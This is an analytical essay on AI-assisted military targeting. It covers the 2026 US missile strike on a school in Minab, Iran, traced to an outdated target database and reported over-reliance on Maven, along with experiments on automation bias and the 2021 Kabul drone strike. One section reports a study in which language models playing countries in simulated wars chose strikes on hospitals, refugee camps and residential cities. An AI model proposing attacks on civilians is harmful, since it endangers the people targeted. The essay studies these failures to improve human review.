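| 100 | 1 hour 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
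| 2,000 | 24 hours | 8 hours |

Adding staff does not speed up a step that only one person can perform. A commander who personally approved all 1,000 targets would have 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review such material and that mistakes will follow.

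These figures are most relevant to targets that staff discover during the day. If a target has been on a list for ten years, somebody could have checked it at any time. Even at the last moment, looking up an address on a public map and comparing it with a recent satellite photograph might take five minutes. For 1,000 targets that is 83 hours of work, which seven people could do in one 12-hour shift.

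### The building next to the naval base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab stood on the same block as naval buildings of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security treats the naval buildings as a lawful target, which few would dispute. The school building had been part of the base, and The New York Times could not establish exactly when it became a school. Satellite images show roughly when it stopped looking like a military building. The images feature in reports by The New York Times, The Washington Post and Michigan Public (2026), which carried an investigation by the broadcaster NPR. They also feature in a report by China's state broadcaster, CCTV (2026), which relayed American reporting.

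| Date | Visible change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A wall separates the school from the base | Michigan Public |
| Mid-2015 to early 2016 | The school gets separate entrances | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| By 2017 | A play area appears on Google Earth | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 2018 | Brightly coloured walls and a football pitch are visible | CCTV |
| 2022 to 2024 | Another wall separates a medical clinic from the base | Michigan Public |

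The New York Times also found that watchtowers near the building had disappeared and that its walls had been painted blue and pink. The disappearance of the watchtowers and the appearance of public entrances and play areas are hard to explain together if the building was still military, although a military building could have pink walls or a sports field. According to Albergotti, Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so people without access to satellite images could have found it too.

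The school was open on the morning of 28 February. When the war began, staff told the children that classes were over and telephoned their parents. Many parents later said they had 30 minutes or less between the first notice and the strike. Airwars (2026), which collected dozens of accounts, quotes a teacher who was in the yard with preschool children at about 11:16 when a missile hit the school steps. The teacher said a second missile hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion and that the second hit that area. Some reports mention three missiles, and Airwars concludes there were at least two.

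Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. An earlier count by the Minab prosecutor gave 156 dead:

- 120 pupils, of whom 73 were boys and 47 were girls;
- 26 teachers, all of them women;
- seven parents;
- a school bus driver and a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door;
- a six-month-old fetus.

Boys had classes on the school's ground floor and girls on the floor above, though many reports call it a girls' school. Early reports put the death toll at 165 to 175, but the prosecutor revised it downward after identifying the bodies.

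The evidence about the weapon points to the United States. The research group Bellingcat verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and Iranian state media showed fragments of one, as ProPublica reported. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. President Trump nonetheless said a week after the strike that Iran had done it. Two days later, he said he did not know enough about it and would accept the inquiry's findings.

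### How the record stayed out of date

A US official told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "targeting error" based on long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency. The New York Times identified the agency as the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US military. The DIA had coded the building as a military target, and officers at Central Command used the agency's data to create coordinates for the strike.

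According to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises, a US intelligence analyst recorded in 2019 that the site looked different. But the analyst used a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so commanders never received the note. Other people reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated its entry.

The database that holds these entries, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Pentagon has been building an automated replacement, MARS, but it is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in 2020 about long-standing weaknesses in the system. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Old records were a problem in earlier wars too, and some US target data in Syria in the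 mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

The target files may have been out of date partly because few people were responsible for checking them. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea. When the war began, the navy became one of the main targets, and Central Command needed many files that analysts had had little reason to keep up to date.

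The age of the images may not fully explain the failure. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall, the entrances and the play area were already visible by then. If the date is right, the old images should have raised doubts, and the failure was that nobody examined them with an open mind or compared them with earlier ones.

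### An inquiry without a published report

Officials cited by CCTV said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Preliminary findings had reached the press by 11 March. Michigan Public reported that a formal investigation would follow, take months, and include interviews with everyone from the strike's planners to those who carried it out.

Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures going back years and involving several layers of possible mistakes, according to Egypt Independent. By early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings, according to an Associated Press reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Later that month, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release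 the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

The inquiry's findings had not been published when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November. By June, according to Airwars, the United States had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base, which is the nearest thing to an official admission. Almost all other information about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials, and later accounts emphasize AI more than earlier ones.

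### Old data that any process could have passed on

Database entries can be wrong without AI. The New York Times recalls NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had wrongly concluded from old maps that the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. The CIA director at the time told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were "spread thin".

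Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups the Minab strike with two US strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021 after the military misidentified them. In March, officials who knew about the inquiry told The New York Times that the Minab strike probably resulted from a common human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources similarly blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists.

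This is strong evidence that a strike like Minab could happen without Maven. But Maven may still have increased the risk, because a system that speeds up strikes also speeds up the use of wrong entries. Suppose one entry in 1,000 lists a civilian building as military, and nobody corrects it. A campaign that strikes 100 targets would have about a 10 per cent chance of hitting at least one such building, and one that strikes 13,000 would hit about 13. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI "can speed up that type of error" if it only copies existing military tasks.

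### A human check that failed

Wrong entries are a known problem, and the US military has procedures for catching them. Officers at Central Command are responsible for checking information from the DIA and are expected to update old information with satellite images of potential targets from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The New York Times reported that investigators were examining the work of all three organisations and did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the data.

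The Decoder describes a further, optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before strikes on the first day of a new campaign, but it remains unclear whether Central Command requested it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs.

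Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dramatically scaled back an office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to Michigan Public. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists cuts to staff working on civilian harm among the causes that the unpublished review reportedly found. Nobody has shown that a larger staff would have reviewed this building.

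Albergotti partly defends the reviewers, arguing that someone who saw only the outdated record and a single photograph, with no earlier image for comparison, would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. That may excuse an individual, but it is also a criticism of the procedure, because a reviewer who receives only the evidence behind the original mistake can do little to correct it.

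The same problem weakens the legal protection that depends on doubt. Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I presumes that a school is civilian if an attacker is unsure, but an officer whose screen labels the school a military building may never feel unsure. The duty to take feasible precautions is more useful because it applies even when the attacker is confident. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows that the attacker failed to take all feasible precautions. That argument is hard to rebut, because there were years in which to check the building and an online search would have taken little time. An urgent threat from the base might have justified a faster strike, but no official has publicly described one.

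### Too much reliance on Maven

The evidence that over-reliance on AI contributed is newer and less direct. In September, officials said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind potential targets, according to CCTV's account of American press reports. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. Palantir also says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported that month.

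If the officials' account is right, staff may have depended too much on Maven, even if it did not malfunction, by relying on it for a check it was not performing. This differs from the usual form of automation bias because Maven may have given no answer about the age of the data, and staff may have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the data had been checked. The software's instructions and training materials would show whether staff had reason to expect a warning, but the Pentagon has not released those either.

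EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives Maven a more active role, citing a Bloomberg report that the system recommended the school site as a target. This is compatible with the DIA having listed the building years earlier, because Maven could have drawn on that list. David Petraeus, a retired US general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have relied on the software to catch any problems.

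Claude's role is even less clear. According to a June 2026 report in The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A company whose model runs inside another company's classified system may have no way to find out.

Maven's accuracy at recognising objects, which comes up in some discussion of Minab, has little bearing on this strike, because the building was at the expected coordinates and the mistake concerned who was using it. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy at about 60 per cent overall, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and below 30 per cent in adverse conditions. These figures are a reason for caution about using Maven to detect vehicles or launchers.

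The IBTimes UK headline that the Pentagon blames its AI system therefore goes beyond the evidence. A correct database entry would probably have kept the school off the target list, and a fresh check could have caught the wrong entry. Removing Maven would not have corrected the entry or led to a fresh check, unless staff had done more checking themselves without it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes a more plausible case against the software, arguing that AI amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make military and legal judgements. Relying on Maven to find stale data would be a clear example, but the evidence that this happened comes from second-hand reports of a review that nobody outside the government can read.

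### Dates, expiry and no-strike lists

Because a building does not move, it is easy to keep its coordinates on file and forget that its use can change. The coordinates for the Minab building were presumably as accurate in 2026 as when it belonged to the base. A precise missile makes an error about a building's use worse, because it reliably hits the recorded location.

The risk grows with the age of a file. If 1 per cent of listed buildings change use each year, a rate invented for illustration, the share that has changed after *t* years is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, or about 7 per cent after seven years and 18 per cent after 20. Only some of those buildings would have become schools or homes. The true rate surely varies. A runway may remain a runway for 50 years, while a building on the edge of a base in a growing town is much more likely to pass to civilians.

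A target file therefore needs to show the date of its evidence. Software usually records when someone last edited an entry, which can be misleading because an officer who copies a ten-year-old description into a new strike plan creates a file with today's date. The reviewers who looked at the Minab building without updating its entry might even have made the entry seem more reliable, if the system counted each review as a confirmation. A useful file would show the date of the newest image, the date when someone last established how people used the building, and what that person relied on.

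It should also describe each building separately. "IRGC naval base" was a reasonable label for the compound, but the wall had divided it into places with different uses. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar who studies satellite images, told NPR soon after the strike that American planners might not have updated their target sets. The problem was not confined to one building, since the clinic had also once been part of the base and later stood behind its own wall.

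If files had an expiry date, the software would block each one from a strike plan after a set period until someone had confirmed the building's use from new evidence. At the same invented rate of change, checking every 90 days would leave about 0.25 per cent of the files out of date. Such a rule could leave a commander with few usable targets at the start of a war, which would be a serious problem if the enemy were about to attack. That is a reason to employ enough analysts in peacetime. A commander could also still approve an expired file for an urgent threat, if it was clearly marked as not recently checked.

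The other safeguard is a no-strike list, a record of places that forces should not attack, such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. Planners check each proposed target against the list before approving a strike. This check is useful only if the list and the target database come from different sources. If officials compile both from the same old records, a building wrongly labeled as military in the database will also be missing from the no-strike list, and the check will seem to confirm the label.

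Public maps, business directories and school records are more independent. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. But a map may show a school that closed years ago, an enemy might add false entries to protect a depot, and many small schools appear on no map. An analyst should therefore review any target that matches a civilian entry, and the absence of a match should not count as evidence that the building is military.

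An accurate list would have helped in Minab even if the school had not been the target. The school stood less than 100 yards from the naval installation, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Planners who knew the school was there would have had to count the pupils in the collateral damage estimate for strikes on the base, and could have considered attacking at night or using a smaller weapon on the nearest buildings.

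Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab mistake, because it can compare more images and documents than any human team. Computer-vision tools for comparing satellite images already existed, but reviewers normally requested a comparison only if they had noticed an anomaly. If the tools ran on every target, the comparison would no longer depend on a reviewer noticing something first. Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

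Larry Lewis, the former government adviser, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. Such features also depend on which databases engineers connect to them. A program that searched only the official target database in February 2026 would have missed the analyst's 2019 note, as the commanders did.

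## Experiments on how people check a machine's recommendation

Armed forces that use targeting software usually point out that a person reviews every recommendation. This review protects civilians only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong recommendation. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with simulated military tasks such as telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The results vary widely. In one experiment people adopted wrong advice about one time in 12, while in another they gave way to random advice two times in three. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether people could check the answer themselves.

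### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Some Central Command staff reportedly made the second kind of error when they expected Maven to flag old data. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious mistakes. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable than the alternative.

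Automation bias and aversion to automation have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents involving the US Patriot air-defence system that killed three people in 2003. The causes included faults in the system's automated tracking and identification, and an established practice of leaving it on automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as its example of aversion. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

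Making reviewers more suspicious reduces automation bias but can increase aversion, so a high refusal rate does not prove that a review works. For example, two reviewers might each refuse 150 of the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. If one refuses at random, they would stop about 15 of the wrong ones, and about 10 per cent of the approved targets would still be wrong. If the other examines the evidence and stops 60, fewer than 5 per cent would be wrong. If an army published only its refusal rate, readers could not tell which kind of review it had.

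### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

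People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it must have contradicted them about half the time, so they switched to the machine's answer in up to 46 per cent of disagreements. They had reason to be unsure of their own answers, since they got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

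People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with a 25 per cent chance of doing so. The chance was about 20 per cent for those with the least and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but not enough to recognise its limits. However, half of the advice was correct, so switching was often the right thing to do, and these figures measure how easily AI advice moved people rather than how often it misled them.

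Confidence also affected how often participants switched their answers after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right. Switching also rose by about 3.5 percentage points in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both a shorter time limit and a more obscured aircraft, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

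### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

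Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. The denominators include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This is doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and cadets who kept their answers in those trials were not rejecting advice. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them, which makes roughly 524 trials with advice, and the analysis covers 516 trials.

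Military training may explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but the study cannot establish this because the groups took the test three years apart. The public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets also knew more about AI and were better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds correct, compared with 52 per cent for the public. However, neither difference predicted who followed wrong advice, and the gap between the groups remained after the researchers allowed for both.

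Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the source of the advice had been tested extensively, while this description made little difference to the comparison group. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true. But it also means that a reassuring figure, such as the 90 per cent that Israeli officers quoted for Lavender, could make a well-trained reviewer less careful if it measures the wrong thing.

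### When the evidence is out of reach

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) made the answer much harder to check in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

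| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct before advice | 72% | 65% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children. Giving the robot a human appearance made little difference, since people changed their answers 65 per cent of the time when a plain text box disagreed with them. Those who changed their answers had been less confident to begin with. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was random. A commander could gain the same unjustified confidence from software that agrees with an analyst for no good reason.

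Cadets in the easier rounds could look at the aircraft again, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory. The two tasks differ in other ways, but this difference probably explains much of the gap. It resembles the difference between checking a photograph of a warehouse and checking a claim that a stranger belongs to an armed group. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick a terrorist from a group of people. Nobody picked person C unaided, but 35 per cent did when told that an AI had identified C. Those who did said they trusted the AI, and one wrote that it "makes no mistakes".

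The experiments closest to a real targeting cell, by contrast, found no automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a replica of a military's decision-support system for targeting. They tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed this gap.

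This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers always defer to machines. But a reviewer can be warier of software than of colleagues and still approve most of its mistakes. Getting reviewers to approve software's recommendations as often as colleagues' is an improvement only if the additional recommendations they approve are sound. Explanations do not reliably help people tell sound recommendations from bad ones. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, with an AI's help. Adding analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed the AI's errors.

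### Advice about how much harm to accept

A reviewer must also judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, a question with no answer to look up. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser next recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again.

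No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of these changes may have been second thoughts rather than responses to the advice. Still, the cadets changed their judgements readily, and a robot influenced them about as much as a person did. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack despite a risk to civilians. The AI's behaviour influenced their decisions, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with it.

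### What a language model might propose

The reviewer's task also depends on the quality of the proposals. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three general-purpose language models in 90 simulated wars. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six countries over 14 turns. On every turn, each country could choose up to three of 30 actions, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the strikes were on civilian targets: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

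| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.9 | 14.8 |

A simulation allowed up to 252 actions (6 × 14 × 3), so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in only about 1.4 per cent of its actions if it used them all. A reviewer could go through dozens of acceptable proposals before meeting an unlawful one, and might well have stopped looking closely by then. The label "civilian hospital" does make the mistake easy to catch, but the Minab school was labelled as military.

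Dual-use targets, such as bridges, ports and power stations, are harder to review because their legality depends on the circumstances. The expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian and dual-use targets rose from about 17 in the first four turns to 28 in the last five. A reviewer who compared each proposal with the previous day's might not notice the gradual increase.

These figures poorly predict what a military system would recommend today. Developers have since released much stronger models, half of the actions on the list were strikes, and the models were playing governments, not advising officers. Drinkall also had no human players for comparison. The benchmark's most useful finding is that models behaved very differently under the same instructions. An army that replaces one model with another may therefore also change the kinds of error its reviewers must catch.

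### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments gave their own answer before they saw the advice. In a targeting cell, the recommendation usually comes first, because it is the reason for opening the file. The reviewer never forms an independent opinion that the machine could contradict. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate before they receive a recommendation, but their participants answered first and still readily deferred to the advice.

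The experiments also gave people far more bad advice than an army would tolerate. In the aircraft study, half of the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with erratic ones. Better software could therefore make fewer mistakes but also make reviewers less likely to notice those that remain.

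Experiments also differ from real targeting in the feedback people receive. Many studies of trust in machines, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes, reveal the right answer after each decision, so participants learn how reliable the machine is. An officer who approves a strike may learn only that the building collapsed. Holbrook's experiments were more realistic in this respect because they gave no feedback on accuracy, but their participants were not soldiers and the task did not resemble real target identification.

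These experiments also do not reproduce the pressure to produce targets. A cadet who rejects advice about an aircraft does not have a superior demanding more aircraft. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that institutions which reward speed and volume narrow the choices before a commander sees them, so some alternatives never appear on the screen. Official rules can also limit a review, as they reportedly did with the 20-second check of suspected junior militants in Gaza.

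For these reasons, hurried staff who review people they cannot see would probably make more errors than the West Point cadets, who made few. The Israeli experiment is a reason not to assume the worst. Neither experiment measured the error rate in a real headquarters, and outsiders know too little about how much time staff had in the first days of the Iran war to estimate one from that.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

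Removing targeting software would prevent errors caused by its faults and by reviewers who trust it too much, but people can make similar mistakes unaided, as a US drone strike in Kabul showed. Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the city's airport, and US forces expected another attack. Intelligence reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Drone crews and analysts followed one for about eight hours, saw it stop at a building they associated with Islamic State, and mistook the water containers that men loaded into it for explosives. The strike killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US-based aid group, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

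The US Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found no violation of the law but blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to treat new information as support for an existing belief). Once the observers suspected Ahmadi, an ordinary day of errands looked to them like preparation for an attack. A child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a viewer would have had to be looking for one to notice.

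No public account attributes the choice of car to targeting software. One Maven team member thought AI on the drone's camera would have saved the family, and it might have detected the child. But the fatal mistake was misinterpreting the car, the men and the containers, all of which the AI would have labelled correctly.

Errors of this kind would therefore still occur without the software, but software can affect how many of them an army makes. Watching each of 1,000 targets for eight hours would keep 333 drones in the air for a full day, so an army that relied on this method could not attack nearly as many people as one that used software. Even if it made mistakes just as often per strike, it might kill fewer civilians in total.

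People may not immediately regain independent judgement when the software is switched off. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. Analysts who have spent months with a targeting system may similarly keep looking for whatever it used to flag.

### What a useful check needs

Reviewers most need evidence that does not come from the machine or its data. Suppose 100 recommendations are wrong. A check against separate evidence might catch 80 of them, while another look at the same records might catch only ten, because whatever caused the software's error will usually mislead the reviewer too. For a building, separate evidence could be a recent photograph, a business listing or a witness who knows what happens inside. For a person, the reviewer needs evidence both that the man is a fighter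 and that he is the one at this location. A camera may help identify him, but showing that he is a fighter usually requires a human source, a document or a record of something he did.

Reviewers also need time, and they should spend part of it looking for innocent explanations. The Kabul observers had eight hours but used them mostly to strengthen their first impression. With a building, analysts can look for such explanations days ahead, then confirm shortly before the strike that its use has not changed. Although a person moves, analysts can determine whether he belongs to an armed group before anyone starts tracking him, because membership does not depend on his location. An urgent opportunity to strike is therefore a poor excuse for never having examined his membership. Only his identity, his location and the people around him need to be left for the final minutes.

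Time to check a recommendation is of little use unless the reviewer also has the authority to refuse it. A reviewer should be able to reject a file because the evidence is weak, without having to prove the machine wrong, and should not answer to someone who counts approved targets. Refusing to approve a building often only delays the strike, since a depot will probably still be there tomorrow, but refusing to approve a person may mean losing track of him for months. Commanders will therefore push harder for approval of strikes on people, even though the evidence is usually weaker, so it makes sense to give someone outside the team hunting a person the power to stop the strike.

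Finally, reviewers need to learn when they were wrong. In Kabul, the correction came largely from outside the military. The most senior US general had called the strike "righteous", and Central Command admitted the mistake only after journalists had investigated who Ahmadi was. After a strike on a building, investigators can look for weapons in the rubble or ask neighbours how people used it. If the target was a person, they have to establish who died, whether the target was among them and what he did, which may be impossible if he left no record of his work.

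An army can also test its reviewers without waiting for a strike. It could add recommendations already known to be right or wrong to the queue, block them from reaching a weapon, and count how many of each kind a reviewer approves. This would distinguish careful reviewers from those who refuse at random. Such test cases are fairly easy to make for buildings, because an army can use sites its troops have since inspected. They are much harder to make for people, because an army seldom confirms that someone is a civilian. The best available cases may be former suspects cleared by a proper investigation, mixed with fighters whose membership has been confirmed by independent evidence.

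## How the type of target changes the risk to civilians

A strike on a target that a reviewer has confirmed as genuine may still kill many people who are not targets. The number depends on what the army attacks, where, and whether it can warn anyone. The table separates people attacked at home from people attacked elsewhere because, in Gaza, this distinction mattered at least as much as whether the target was a person or a building.

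| | Building | Person away from home | Listed person at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can be wrong | How people use it | Who he is, or whether he fights | Who he is, whether he is there and who is with him |
| How fast information goes out of date | Its use may change over years, its occupants within hours | His location changes within minutes | His presence changes within hours |
| What a camera in the air can check | Walls, vehicles and entrances, but seldom the rooms | Weapons and movements, but not membership of a group | Who enters and leaves, if a drone is watching |
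| Whether the attacker can warn civilians | Usually, because the building stays put | Rarely, because he would escape | Rarely, because he would leave with them |
| Where the strike lands | On the object and anyone inside or close by | Wherever the attacker chooses to hit him, including open ground | On his family and often his neighbours |
| How many candidates software can produce | As many as there are buildings with a suspected military use | Up to the whole population it scores | As many as there are listed people with a known address |

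Information about a building can be years out of date, and information about a person's location can be hours out of date. The school building in Minab had stopped looking military about nine years before missiles hit it, while one listed man in Gaza left home in the seven hours before the air force bombed the house. But a building's occupants can change as quickly as a man's location, so a strike on either kind of target needs a fresh count of the people inside.

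Bombing a listed person at home combines the risks of targeting people and targeting buildings. The army may be wrong about the man, and the strike will also hit everyone else in the building. The army cannot warn them, because he would leave too, and it cannot wait until the house is empty, because he has to be inside.

Where an attack happens can limit the number of deaths even when the identification is completely wrong. By the survivor's account, the US attack near Barisha hit no fighters. It killed only two people because they were in a vehicle on a road, while the same mistake about a man asleep at home could have killed his whole family.

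Software that scores a population can always propose more people, because lowering the threshold adds those ranked just below it. C., one of the Israeli intelligence officers, told Abraham that when a strike fell through, officers moved on to the next target because they had "another 36,000 waiting". An army with that many alternatives could refuse every strike on a crowded house and still have targets left. By the officers' accounts, the army instead used the alternatives to keep up the pace of bombing. Candidate buildings run out sooner than people, as long as analysts require evidence of military use and not just any link to an armed group.

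### A model with invented numbers

Suppose an army bombs the homes of 100 listed people. It has identified 90 per cent of them correctly, each is at home 80 per cent of the time, and every strike kills the ten other people in the house, all of them civilians. These numbers are invented to show which factors matter most.

Of the 100 people, 90 are fighters, and 72 of those fighters are at home and die. Eight of the ten wrongly listed people also die, along with 1,000 relatives and neighbours. The strikes therefore kill 1,008 civilians and 72 fighters, or 14 civilians for each fighter. The general formula is:

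civilian deaths per fighter killed = (n + q × (1 − p)) ÷ (p × q)

Here p is the share of listed people who are fighters, q is the chance that a listed person is at home, and n is the number of other people in the house.

| 100 strikes (invented numbers) | Valid targets hit | Civilian deaths | Civilian deaths per valid target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at home, 90% correctly identified, 80% present | 72 | 1,008 | 14 |
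| The same, but 99% correctly identified | 79 | 1,001 | 12.6 |
| The same as the first row, but presence confirmed | 90 | 1,010 | 11.2 |
| The same as the first row, but five other people in the house | 72 | 508 | 7.1 |
| Person alone outdoors, 90% correctly identified, presence confirmed | 90 | 10 | 0.11 |
| Building with ten occupants, 90% correctly identified, no warning | 90 | 1,000 | 11 |
| The same building, but nine occupants leave after a warning | 90 | 100 | 1.1 |

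Raising correct identification from 90 to 99 per cent lowers the ratio for homes by only about a tenth, because almost none of the dead were on the list. It prevents about seven of the eight deaths from mistaken identity, but the other 1,000 people still die. Halving the number of people in the house lowers the ratio far more.

Outdoors, the same improvement in identification cuts the ratio from 0.11 to 0.01, because civilians there die only when they are mistaken for targets. Better identification software therefore prevents a large share of civilian deaths if an army attacks people when they are alone, but very few if it bombs their homes.

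Unlike better identification, a warning protects people even when the army has wrongly identified their building. In the model, 10 of the 100 buildings have no military use, and the warning saves 90 of the 100 people in those 10. An innocent man on a target list doesn't have this protection because nobody warns him.

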